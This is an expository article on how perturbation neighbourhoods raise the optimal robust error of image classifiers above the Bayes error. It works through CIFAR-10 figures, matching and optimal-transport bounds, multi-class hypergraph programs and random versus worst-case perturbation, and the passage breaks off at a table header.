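# Bayes error and robust accuracy: how perturbation neighbourhoods add label noise

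## Bayes error, perturbation neighbourhoods and robust accuracy

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Some inputs do not contain enough information to determine the right class. The same blurred image may show a cat in one case and a dog in another, and no function of the pixels can be right both times. The Bayes error is the error that even the best possible classifier makes because of this ambiguity. Very slight, carefully chosen changes to an image can also often make a neural network output a different class. Robust accuracy measures resistance to such changes as the share of examples for which the classifier gives the right label to both the original input and every slightly altered version of it.

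Ordinary accuracy can be at most one minus the Bayes error. The same upper bound applies to robust accuracy, because the robust requirement is stricter. But the best possible robust accuracy can be far below this bound, even when almost every input has a clear label.

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image has 32×32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares ordinary and robust classifiers on these data. The best ordinary model labels 99.5% of the test images correctly, so the Bayes error is probably no more than about 0.5%. The most robust model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, but only 75.28% when an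 attacker may change each of the 3,072 numbers by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

### The Bayes error

The posterior, p(y|x), is the probability of each label y given the input x. The best a classifier can do at x is to output the label with the largest posterior, and it is then wrong with probability 1 minus that posterior. The Bayes error β is the average of this quantity over all inputs:

β = E[ 1 − max_k p(y = k | x) ]

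A second definition makes β the lowest error that any measurable classifier can reach (measurability rules out only pathological functions). Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, start from this definition and use its equivalence to the posterior formula, which for two classes is the average of the smaller posterior. The definitions agree because one can choose a classifier's output at each input separately. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, obtains the minimal error this way, minimising it point by point. The robust requirement removes the freedom to choose outputs separately, because it ties the output at each input to the outputs at all nearby inputs.

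Suppose that 90% of people label a certain image "cat" and 10% label it "dog", and that these shares are the posterior probabilities. A classifier that outputs "cat" for this image is wrong 10% of the time, and one that outputs "dog" is wrong 90% of the time, so the lowest possible error on the image is 10%. If one image in five were like this and the rest were unambiguous, the Bayes error β would be 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and no classifier could exceed 98% accuracy.

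Such votes exist for CIFAR-10, in a dataset called CIFAR-10H. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements of the test images, about 51 per image, and used them to estimate p(y|x). Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found that the annotators were unanimous on only 35.7% of the images, and that their disagreements fall on pairs such as cat and dog or deer and horse. However, one stray vote in fifty is enough to break unanimity, and it adds only about 2% error at that image. That vote can come from a careless click as well as from real doubt.

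Those votes mix two sources of uncertainty. One is information missing from the image. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog, with too little detail to tell which. Shrinking a photograph to 32×32 pixels also removes information. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, point out that the makers of CIFAR-10 searched the internet for images by class name and then shrank them, whereas the CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken versions. The votes can therefore be more uncertain than the original labels. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the estimate of β from the votes is higher than an existing neural network's error on the test images, which would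 be impossible for the true minimum error except by chance in the sample.

The other source is annotators' mistakes, where the picture is clear and the label is wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag 275 suspicious labels in the CIFAR-10 test set and showed each image to five workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it, which happened for 54 images, or 0.54% of the test set. In 18 of these cases a majority preferred the algorithm's alternative, so the original label was plainly a mistake. In another 32 the workers reached no majority at all, which looks more like missing information. (The workers saw only the flagged images, so the test set may contain further errors.)

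Labelling mistakes and lost image detail both produce label noise, a mismatch between the label assigned to an input and its true label or label distribution. The formula for β combines the two if p(y|x) describes the labels as recorded. Relabelling can remove only the noise that comes from mistakes, because it does not restore the lost detail.

### Neighbourhoods and the optimal robust error

The perturbation neighbourhood of an input x is the set of all inputs x′ within distance ε of x, as measured by a norm. Most papers use the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

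The usual ℓ∞ radii for CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Each of an image's 3,072 values can therefore change by up to two or eight brightness steps, all at the same time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a contest for programs that prove properties of neural networks, still uses both radii. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the benchmark behind Bunzel's comparison, uses 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2.

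The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms permit quite different changes. Moving all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length about 1.74, far outside an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 can move a single number by half its full range, which exceeds an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without both the norm and the radius.

Robust accuracy is the share of examples (x, y) for which the classifier outputs y at every x′ in the neighbourhood of x. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call this "astuteness" in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They use "robust" for the weaker property that the output stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, whether or not it is correct. A classifier that outputs "cat" for everything has this weaker property at every input, but its robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set is 10%, because one test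 image in ten is a cat. Some authors use stricter or looser definitions, which lead to different upper limits on robust accuracy.

The optimal robust error R* is the lowest robust error, 1 minus robust accuracy, that any classifier h can reach at a given ε:

R* = inf_h P( h(x′) ≠ y for some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε )

*On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) calls this quantity the "adversarial Bayes risk", and Zhang and Sun call it the "irreducible robustness error". Frank, confusingly, writes R with a subscript star for the ordinary Bayes error.

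The proof that R* ≥ β takes two lines:

1. Every input x lies in its own neighbourhood, at distance 0, so an example with h(x) ≠ y is always a robust error as well.
2. The robust error of any h is therefore at least its ordinary error, which is at least β; since this holds for every h, R* ≥ β.

The same reasoning shows that R* cannot fall as ε grows, because a larger neighbourhood contains the smaller one. R* and β are equal at ε = 0. For larger ε they need not be equal, and the proof does not limit how far R* can rise above β.

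R* depends on which inputs are close together, whereas β does not. Moving every input to a new position, along with its posterior, would leave β unchanged but could greatly change R*. Suppose one image is certainly a cat, another is certainly a dog, and a third lies within ε of both. The first two images add nothing to β. But a classifier has to give the third image a single label, so at least one of the first two becomes a robust error.

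### Attacks and certificates

Even for one fixed classifier, robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly. At a radius of 8/255, each colour value in an image can take up to 17 levels, so a single CIFAR-10 image can have about 10^3780 neighbours. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known shortcut works in every case. Researchers instead compute upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy.

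An attack is a search for a perturbation that makes the classifier output a wrong label. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss (a numerical penalty for wrong outputs) and moves the result back into the neighbourhood if it leaves. If the search succeeds, the example is a robust error, but if it fails, a better search might still succeed. Attack-measured robust accuracy, the share of test examples on which the attack fails, is therefore an upper bound on the classifier's robust accuracy on those examples. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the examples where the earlier ones failed. Bunzel's 75.28% is a figure of this kind.

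A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in the neighbourhood can cause a misclassification. Interval bound propagation is one simple way to get one. It starts from the range of values each pixel may take, calculates the range each unit in the next layer of the network may take, and continues to the final class scores. If the lowest possible score for the right class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, the example is provably robust. The calculated ranges tend to be wider than the true ones, so this method can fail to certify examples that are robust. Complete verifiers avoid that problem by splitting the question into smaller cases until they can answer it, but the time they need can grow exponentially. Certified robust accuracy, the share of test examples with a proof, is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

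Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both bounds for several networks on CIFAR-10. They trained "teacher" networks on attacked images, then trained "student" networks to imitate the teachers while remaining easy to certify.

| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Unperturbed accuracy | Certified (lower bound) | Under AutoAttack (upper bound) |
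|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| Student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | about 0% | 41.99% |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |

The bracket for the student's robust accuracy at 8/255 is less than one percentage point wide, but the teacher's is too wide to tell us much. The teacher's "about 0%" means that the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so the teacher may still be robust on some of them.

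Neither bound measures R*, because each describes one classifier and R* is a minimum over all of them. A certificate does give an approximate upper bound on R*. The student's certified accuracy of 65.08% at 2/255 shows that a robust error of 34.92% is attainable on the test images, so R* at that radius should be no higher than about 34.92%, allowing for chance in the choice of test images. An attack does not strictly give an upper bound, because a stronger attack might reduce the accuracy of the network with 75.28%. A different network might also do better, so poor results from any number of networks cannot show that R* is high. Showing that requires an argument about the data.

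### Why robust accuracy may be low

A low robust accuracy can have three causes, and the remedy depends on which is at work.

The data may limit robust accuracy. In that case R* is high, and neither a larger network nor a better training method will help. Only a smaller ε or more informative inputs could raise the ceiling. Zhang and Sun argue that Bayes error limits certified training in this way, and they calculate a ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10.

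Alternatively, a robust classifier may exist but training may fail to find it. Yang and colleagues defend this explanation. In four image datasets, they found that examples with different labels are much farther apart than the usual values of ε, except for a few noisy or duplicated images. Robustly trained networks also did much better on their training images than on test images, which suggests a shortcoming in the training methods.

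Finally, robust accuracy may require the wrong label, because it requires the original label throughout the neighbourhood, even where the perturbation has changed what the picture shows. Croce and colleagues say that the usual radii are meant to be small enough to prevent this. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that they are. It reports a network that reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and people who were shown the perturbed images that the network had misclassified also misclassified many of them.

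A bad definition need not raise R*, although it is easy to mistake one for a limit set by the data. Suppose a perturbed cat image looks like a dog, and no original dog image lies within ε of it. A classifier can satisfy the definition by outputting "cat" there, which improves its robust accuracy even though most people would call that label wrong.

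## Why nearby inputs with different labels force errors

No classifier can be robustly correct on two examples with different labels if their perturbation neighbourhoods overlap, because it would have to output both labels at every input the neighbourhoods share. The image that lay within ε of both a cat and a dog is one such input.

In any norm, the ε-neighbourhoods of two inputs overlap exactly when the inputs are at most 2ε apart. If they are, their midpoint lies within ε of each. Conversely, if a point z is within ε of both, they are at most 2ε apart by the triangle inequality. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the neighbourhoods of two images with different labels overlap whenever none of the images' 3,072 colour values differ by more than 16/255, even if neither image lies in the other's neighbourhood.

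Each conflict between nearby inputs with different labels forces at least one error, but ten conflicts can force fewer than ten. If they all involve the same example, a classifier can get that example wrong and the others right. R* is the smallest total probability of the examples a classifier must get wrong so that no conflicts remain among the rest.

### A single boundary on a line

Let x be uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and let the label be the sign of x. The input determines the label, so the Bayes error β is zero. The classifier that outputs the sign of x makes no ordinary errors. But if a perturbation can move x by up to ε = 0.1, it can move an example from 0.06 to −0.04, where the output is wrong. The same is true of every example within 0.1 of the boundary. These examples occupy 0.2 of the interval's length of 2, so the classifier's robust error is 10%.

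Pairing up conflicting examples shows whether another classifier could do better, because any classifier must fail on at least half of the probability that the pairs cover. If each x between 0 and 0.2 is paired with x − 0.2, the two members of each pair are exactly 2ε apart, and the pairs cover everything from −0.2 to 0.2, or 20% of the probability. Every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 10%. The sign classifier reaches this bound, so R* = 10%. Pairing x with its mirror image −x gives a lower bound of only 5%, because those pairs conflict only when x is within 0.1 of the boundary, which covers 10% of the probability.

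Both pairings give valid lower bounds on R*, though the mirror pairing's bound is weaker. Any classifier gives an upper bound on R*. When a pairing's lower bound equals a classifier's upper bound, neither bound can be improved.

The same reasoning gives R* = ε for every ε up to 0.5. Beyond that, R* stays at 50%, because a classifier that outputs the same label everywhere has 50% error. At ε = 0.1, any threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 gives the same 10% robust error as the sign classifier. With the threshold at 0.1, every negative example is robustly correct and all the positive examples between 0 and 0.2 fail. That classifier has an ordinary error of 5%, so two classifiers with the same optimal robust error can differ in ordinary accuracy.

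Now flip 5% of the labels at random, at every position. The posterior of the more likely label is 95% everywhere, so β = 5%. For an example within 0.1 of the boundary, the sign classifier outputs both labels somewhere in the neighbourhood, so it fails whichever label the example carries. Those are 10% of the examples. On the other 90% its output is constant throughout the neighbourhood, and it fails only where the label was flipped:

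0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

A pairing again confirms that no classifier does better:

- Pair the unflipped positive examples between 0 and 0.2 with the unflipped negative examples 0.2 to their left. These pairs force errors on at least 9.5% of all examples.
- Pair each flipped example with an unflipped one of the opposite label, 0.2 further from the boundary. Within 0.2 of either end of the interval there is no room for this, so use an unflipped example at the same position. All the flipped examples find partners, which forces errors on another 5%.

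No example appears in two pairs, so the two amounts add up to 14.5%. The Bayes error alone would allow 95% accuracy, but robust accuracy cannot exceed 85.5%. Most of the shortfall comes from the boundary, since correcting every flipped label would lower R* only to 10%. The flips add 4.5 percentage points to R* rather than 5 because some fall on examples near the boundary that fail anyway.

### From pairs to a matching

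On a finite dataset with two labels, finding the best pairing is a standard problem in graph theory. Each example is a node, and an edge joins every two examples that conflict. A matching is a set of edges that share no nodes. If all examples have equal weight, a matching of m edges forces at least m errors, one for each pair.

An upper bound comes from choosing examples to give up, so that every edge has at least one end among them. The examples that remain do not conflict, and a classifier can output the right label throughout each of their neighbourhoods. The König–Egerváry theorem states that the largest matching has as many edges as the smallest such set has examples, provided that every edge joins one class to the other. With two labels this always holds. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turn this into a procedure:

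1. Compute the distance between every example of one class and every example of the other.
2. Draw an edge wherever the distance is at most 2ε.
3. Find the largest matching with a standard assignment algorithm.
4. Divide the number of matched pairs by the number of examples. The result is R* for this dataset.

Step 3 needs care because pairing examples in arbitrary order can miss the largest matching. With ε = 1 and four examples on a line at −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3, with alternating labels, each example conflicts with those next to it. If we pair the middle two first, the outer two have no partners left, and the lower bound is one error in four. Pairing the left two and the right two gives the correct answer, two errors in four.

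If the matching is not as large as possible, we can enlarge it by finding a path between two unmatched examples that alternates between edges outside and inside the matching. Swapping the two kinds of edge along this path adds one pair. When no such path is left, the matching is as large as possible. To choose which examples to give up, we mark the unmatched examples of the first class and everything that alternating paths can reach from them. We then give up the marked examples of the second class and the unmarked examples of the first. This removes every conflict, because a marked example of the first class conflicts only with marked examples of the second, and it takes exactly one example from each matched pair.

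The method also works when examples have different probabilities, because an example can split its probability among several partners, as long as the parts do not add up to more than the whole. Suppose label A occurs only at 0, with probability 0.4, and label B occurs at −1.5 and 1.5, with probability 0.3 each. Let ε = 1. The Bayes error is zero, but the A example conflicts with both B examples, which lie 1.5 away. Each conflict alone forces an error of at least 0.3, but the two bounds cannot be added, because their sum of 0.6 would use more than the A example's 0.4. The largest matching pairs 0.3 of A with one B example and the remaining 0.1 with the other, so the error is at least 0.4. A classifier that always predicts B is wrong only on the A example and has an error of exactly 0.4, so R* = 0.4.

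Three classifiers for these data show how much depends on where the boundary lies:

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs A between −0.75 and 0.75, B elsewhere | 0% | 100% |
| Outputs B everywhere | 40% | 40% |
| Outputs A strictly between −0.5 and 0.5, B elsewhere | 0% | 40% |

The first classifier puts its boundaries halfway between the examples, so a perturbation can move any of the three across a boundary. Its ordinary error is therefore 0 and its robust error is 1. In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2020) warns against confusing R* with the robust error of a classifier that minimises ordinary error, because R* can be strictly lower. The third classifier reaches R* without losing any ordinary accuracy. It assigns the overlaps to B, so it classifies A correctly unless a perturbation moves A into an overlap.

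### The optimal transport theorem

Where the data have infinitely many possible inputs, optimal transport takes the place of matching. Think of the inputs of one class as a heap of earth and those of the other as a hole of the same volume. A transport plan specifies how much earth goes from each place in the heap to each place in the hole, and a cost function sets a price per unit for each route. The optimal transport cost is the lowest total price at which a plan can fill the hole. For robust classification, a route is free if its two ends are close enough to conflict, and otherwise costs 1 per unit:

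c(x, x′) = 0 if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2ε, and 1 otherwise

With one unit of earth, the optimal cost C is the share that has to take a paid route. The rest, 1 − C, is the largest share of one class that can be paired with conflicting examples of the other. For two equally likely classes, Bhagoji and colleagues prove that

R* = ½ (1 − C)

The factor is ½ because only one of the two examples in each pair has to fail. In the uniform example, a plan can pair 20% of the positive class with conflicting negative examples, so C = 0.8 and R* = 10%. After the label flips, that share is 29%, so C = 0.71 and R* = 14.5%. At ε = 0, only identical inputs conflict. C is then the total variation distance, a standard measure of how little two distributions overlap, and the formula gives the Bayes error.

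If one class is more likely than the other, part of the more likely class cannot be paired, like 0.2 of the B examples above. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, describe this case as optimal partial transport, in which a plan may leave some probability mass unmoved.

The pair argument proves that R* is at least ½ (1 − C). Bhagoji and colleagues use Kantorovich duality to prove that some classifier attains this bound. This theorem replaces the search for the cheapest plan with a search for the best prices. The prices can be pictured as those of a haulier who buys earth at x for f(x) and sells it at x′ for g(x′), where the markup g(x′) − f(x) may never exceed the cost c(x, x′). By the theorem, the haulier's greatest possible profit equals C.

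Let C be the smallest possible fraction of pairs with non-overlapping neighbourhoods when first-class examples are matched with second-class examples. This is an optimal transport problem, and every classifier gives a feasible solution to its dual. Let f(x) be 0 if the classifier is robustly correct on a first-class example at x, and 1 if not. Let g(x′) be 1 if it is robustly correct on a second-class example at x′, and 0 if not. The difference g(x′) − f(x) is 1 only when the classifier is robustly correct on both examples, which is impossible if their neighbourhoods overlap. For every other pair, the difference is at most 0, so its average over the matched pairs is at most C. When the two classes are equally common, this average equals 1 minus twice the classifier's robust error, so the robust error is at least (1 − C)/2.

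The lower bound ½(1 − C) is attained if some optimal dual variables correspond to a classifier, which requires them all to be 0 or 1. A value in between would count an example as partly correct. The proof constructs suitable values with a continuous version of the alternating paths. It starts from the inputs that the optimal transport plan matches with inputs they do not conflict with, adds every input of the other class that conflicts with them, then adds the partners of those inputs under the plan, and so on. A classifier with robust error ½(1 − C) therefore exists, although it may not be a practical neural network. If only certain classifiers are allowed, such as networks of a fixed design, the formula is still a lower bound but may not be attainable.

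Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a shorter proof of the same formula. It relies on Strassen's theorem, which expresses the transport cost through sets instead of plans:

C = sup_A [ p₁(A) − p₀(A^2ε) ]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the input distributions of the two classes, A ranges over closed sets, and A^2ε contains every input within 2ε of A. A classifier that is to be robustly correct on the class 1 examples in A has to give up all class 0 examples in A^2ε. The best A makes this exchange as favourable as possible. In the example with flipped labels, let A run from 0 to 1. It holds 95% of the positive examples. The enlarged set starts at −0.2 and holds 24% of the negative ones: 19% to the left of zero and the 5% with flipped labels to the right. The difference is 0.71, as before. (Their separate formula for two uniform distributions lacks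 the factor ½, and would give 20% for the example without flips.)

The same paper also shows that R* reaches 50%, no better than guessing, exactly when one class can be turned into the other without moving any probability mass farther than 2ε. In the uniform example, shifting the negative half onto the positive half moves everything by 1, so this happens at ε = 0.5. Pydi and Jog also derive a lower bound on R* from the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the mass must move, but this average is a much poorer guide. In the same example, the bound is zero at ε = 0.5, where R* is 50%. They describe such bounds as often too loose to use in practice.

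Dohmatob proves the lower bound for more general attacks, including ones that no distance can describe, such as erasing pixels. Equality can fail in this general setting, but it holds for distances under which any two inputs have a midpoint. Without a midpoint, two examples could be 2ε apart with no valid input between them. Dohmatob writes ε for the largest distance between conflicting examples, where the other papers write 2ε. For neighbourhoods of radius ε, the threshold ε still gives a correct bound, but a weaker one (5% instead of 10% in the uniform example).

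### More than two classes

With three or more labels, a single perturbed input can be reached from several classes, so pairs of examples no longer contain all the relevant information. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) replaces the graph with a conflict hypergraph, whose edges, called hyperedges, can each contain any number of examples. The examples in a hyperedge all have different labels, and their neighbourhoods all share at least one input.

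Their method covers randomised classifiers, which assign a probability to each label at every input and then draw one. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. Let p_v be the probability of example v, and let q_v be the probability that the classifier outputs its label at the worst input in its neighbourhood. The highest robust accuracy is the solution of a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear:

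maximise Σ p_v q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and, for every hyperedge e, Σ_{v∈e} q_v ≤ 1

The constraint on hyperedges extends the pair argument to larger groups. At an input that all the examples in e can reach, the probabilities of their labels add up to at most 1. Each q_v is at most the probability of its label there, so the q_v also add up to at most 1. Conversely, for any values that satisfy the constraints, some classifier achieves them. At each input z, this classifier can give each label the largest q_v among the examples with that label that can reach z. These examples form a hyperedge, so the probabilities add up to at most 1.

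Suppose three equally likely examples with three different labels sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle in the plane. Use Euclidean distance and ε = 1. If the sides are 1.9 long, each two neighbourhoods overlap, but no point lies within distance 1 of all three corners. If the sides are 1.7 long, the centre of the triangle does. The lowest possible robust errors are:

| Side length | Program with pairs only | Full program (randomised) | Deterministic classifiers (R*) |
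|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1.7 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With sides of 1.7, the attacker can move every example to the centre. All three labels are then equally likely, and the classifier is right a third of the time. The program with pairs only understates the error because it permits q_v = ½ for all three examples. These values satisfy every pairwise constraint, but the label probabilities at the centre would have to sum to 1½. (Dai and colleagues print the corresponding accuracies, ½ and ⅓, as if they were errors.) The three-way conflict matters only if no example has more than half of the probability. Otherwise, the best choice is to output the most probable example's label everywhere, whether or not the attacker can reach the centre.

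With sides of 1.9, a randomised classifier can do better than a deterministic one. A classifier that chooses evenly between the two possible labels in each overlap is right half the time on every example. A deterministic classifier has to favour one label in each overlap, so it can be robustly correct on only one of the three examples. R* as usually defined, with deterministic classifiers, can therefore be higher than the program's optimal value. With two classes the two values are equal, because the program always has an optimal solution in which every q_v is 0 or 1.

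The triangle with sides of 1.9 has no counterpart in the ℓ∞ norm, where the neighbourhoods are boxes. If every two boxes in a set overlap, then all of them share a point, because the same is true of intervals in each coordinate. Pairwise distances are therefore enough to find every ℓ∞ hyperedge. With Euclidean distance, one has to check whether a ball of radius ε can enclose all the examples in the set.

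For deterministic classifiers, conflicts between pairs of examples are enough to determine R*, even with many classes. R* is the total weight of the examples left out of the heaviest set in which no two examples conflict. Finding that set is NP-hard in general. The linear program is easier to solve for a given list of hyperedges, but the list can be enormous. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 have about 10^37 subsets with at most one image per class, and each could in principle be a hyperedge.

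Dai and colleagues therefore bound the error from above and below. For the lower bound, they drop all hyperedges above a certain size, such as three or four. Removing these constraints can only raise the maximum accuracy, so the computed error cannot exceed the true error. The reduced program describes an easier task, in which the attacker must also give the classifier a short list of labels that includes the right one.

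The upper bound on the error uses a generalisation of the Caro–Wei theorem, which guarantees a conflict-free set of a certain size. The simplest version puts the examples in random order and keeps each one that comes before everything it conflicts with. An example v with d_v conflicts is kept with probability 1/(d_v + 1), so some order keeps examples with a total probability of at least the sum of p_v/(d_v + 1). For the triangle this gives an accuracy of ⅓, which is exact for deterministic classifiers. For the A and B examples it guarantees an accuracy of only 43%, although 60% is possible. At the radii commonly used for image data, the two bounds are nearly equal and larger hyperedges make little difference.

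### Other losses, and estimates from samples

The theory so far counts errors, but neural networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, extend the theory to this loss and many others. As in the hypergraph program, they obtain one constraint for each group of examples from different classes, and dropping the constraints on large groups still leaves a valid lower bound.

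The best classifier can change with the loss. In the earlier A and B examples, a classifier that minimises errors always outputs B in the two overlaps, so it misclassifies every A there. Under cross-entropy, giving A zero probability would make the loss infinite whenever A is the right label. The best choice in the overlaps is to give A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.6, for an average loss of about 0.67. A network that has reached the lowest possible robust cross-entropy can therefore behave quite differently from one that has reached R*.

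The matching and the linear program calculate the optimum for a particular set of examples. The goal is usually to find R* for the distribution the examples came from, and the sample value is too low on average. This is because a classifier that is optimal for the whole distribution has an expected robust error of R* on the sample, and the classifier that is optimal for the sample does at least as well there. In many dimensions the difference can be large, because a sample may contain no two conflicting examples even where the classes come close together. A sample value of zero is therefore weak evidence that R* is zero. Dohmatob points out that the number of examples needed to estimate the transport cost reliably typically grows exponentially with the dimension.

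When neighbourhoods have a sharp edge, a tiny shift in the data can also change the lowest possible error a lot. Kim and Kwon place three equally likely examples with different labels at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They let ε = 1 and measure distance by the sum of the absolute changes in the two coordinates. All three examples can be perturbed to (0, 0), so the lowest error is 2/3. If the third example moves left by any amount, it is more than 2 away from both others and no longer conflicts with them, so the lowest error falls to 1/3. An estimate of R* from samples can therefore be far off even when the sample resembles the distribution very closely.

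To avoid such jumps, Kim and Kwon replace the fixed radius with a smooth penalty, such as (distance/ε)^p with p > 1. The attacker can then move an example any distance, but longer moves incur a larger penalty, and the attacker maximises the error minus the penalty. They prove central limit theorems for this modified problem. With n examples, the sample value is approximately normally distributed around its own average, with a spread proportional to 1/√n. That average may still differ from the value for the whole distribution. A second theorem removes this bias, but only after adding random noise to the inputs, which changes the quantity again.

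They also bound how much the loss of a classifier that is optimal for the sample exceeds that of the best possible classifier for the whole distribution. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, their general bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples. For inputs with 3,072 colour values, halving the bound would take 2^3072 times as many examples. The bound shrinks faster if the data are bounded and effectively occupy far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates.

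## Random perturbation compared with worst-case perturbation

Within the same neighbourhood, random noise and an attacker can both raise the lowest possible error above the Bayes error β. The effect of noise is easier to calculate, because it only requires averaging over the neighbourhood. The lowest possible error under noise is a lower bound on R*, though often a very weak one.

### Convolution

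Take each example (x, y), move x to a point drawn uniformly from its perturbation neighbourhood, and keep the label y. The moved examples follow the convolved distribution, named after the operation that gives its densities. Let f_k(x) be the joint density of input x and label k, and let v be the uniform density on the neighbourhood of 0. The joint density after the move is

(f_k ∗ v)(z) = ∫ f_k(z − u) v(u) du

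This is the average of f_k over the neighbourhood of z. Zhang and Sun describe the process in terms of the examples. Each example spreads its label over its whole neighbourhood, so an input that lies in several neighbourhoods receives several labels.

In the earlier example where x is uniform between −1 and 1 and the label is its sign, let ε = 0.1. The neighbourhood of z = 0.05 runs from −0.05 to 0.15, and three quarters of it is positive. Convolution therefore lowers the posterior of the positive label at 0.05 from 100% to 75%. At the boundary the posterior is 50%, and at points more than 0.1 from the boundary it does not change. Averaged over all inputs, the Bayes error rises from 0 to 2.5%.

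Convolution can never lower the Bayes error. The highest possible accuracy, 1 − β, is the integral of max_k f_k(x) over all x, and the proof compares this integral before and after the move:

1. At every input, f_k is at most max_j f_j. Its average over the neighbourhood of z is therefore at most the average of max_j f_j over the same neighbourhood.
2. This holds for every label k, including the one with the largest average. The maximum of the averages is thus at most the average of the maxima: max_k (f_k ∗ v)(z) ≤ ((max_k f_k) ∗ v)(z).
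3. Integrate both sides over z. The left side gives the highest possible accuracy on the convolved distribution. The right side gives 1 − β, because averaging with v moves mass around without changing the total.

Zhang and Sun prove the result with integrals, but there is also an argument without them. Anyone who has the original input can add the noise to it and then apply the best classifier for noisy inputs, so noisy inputs cannot allow higher accuracy than the originals. The two Bayes errors are equal if each neighbourhood has a single label that is most likely throughout it, because noise may then change the posteriors but not the best output.

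### From the average to the worst case

Write β_ε for the Bayes error of the convolved distribution. Then

β ≤ β_ε ≤ R*

The second inequality holds because a worst case is at least as bad as an average. If a classifier h outputs a wrong label on a random perturbation of x, the example is a robust error, because the perturbed input lies in the neighbourhood of x. The robust error of h is therefore at least its average error under random perturbation, which is at least β_ε. Since this is true of every h, R* ≥ β_ε.

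For the uniform example, the three values are 0%, 2.5% and 10%. With 5% of the labels flipped at random, they become 5%, 7.25% and 14.5%.

The proof of the second inequality works for any rule that moves each example by at most ε, not only for uniform noise, and the rule may depend on the label. The Bayes error after any such move is a lower bound on R*. The first inequality needs noise that does not depend on the label, because a rule that pushed all cats one way and all dogs the other could make the classes easier to tell apart and so reduce the Bayes error.

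### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose two equally likely classes are normally distributed on a line, as N(−μ, σ²) and N(μ, σ²). Let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The best ordinary classifier outputs the sign of x. It misclassifies a positive example when noise shifts it left by more than μ, so β = Q(μ/σ).

For ε < μ, two bounds give R*:

- The sign classifier is robustly correct on a positive example only if x > ε. It fails with probability Q((μ − ε)/σ), and by symmetry the same holds for negative examples, so R* is at most this large.
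- Moving every positive example left by ε and every negative example right by ε produces the classes N(μ − ε, σ²) and N(−(μ − ε), σ²). Their Bayes error is Q((μ − ε)/σ), so R* is at least this large.

Therefore

R* = Q((μ − ε)/σ)

If ε ≥ μ, an attacker can make the two classes coincide, so R* = 50%. Pydi and Jog derive the same result from the transport theorem, using a transport plan that shifts part of one class by exactly 2ε. They also point out that for ε > μ the sign classifier does worse than a classifier that always gives the same answer.

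With means −2 and 2, unit variance and ε = 1, the Bayes error is Q(2) = 2.28% and R* is Q(1) = 15.87%. Under uniform random perturbation the best boundary stays at 0, by symmetry. A positive example that the noise moves by u lands on the wrong side with probability Q(2 + u), and averaging this over u from −1 to 1 gives about 4.15%. Other values of ε show how the two kinds of perturbation diverge:

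| ε | Bayes error after random perturbation | R* |
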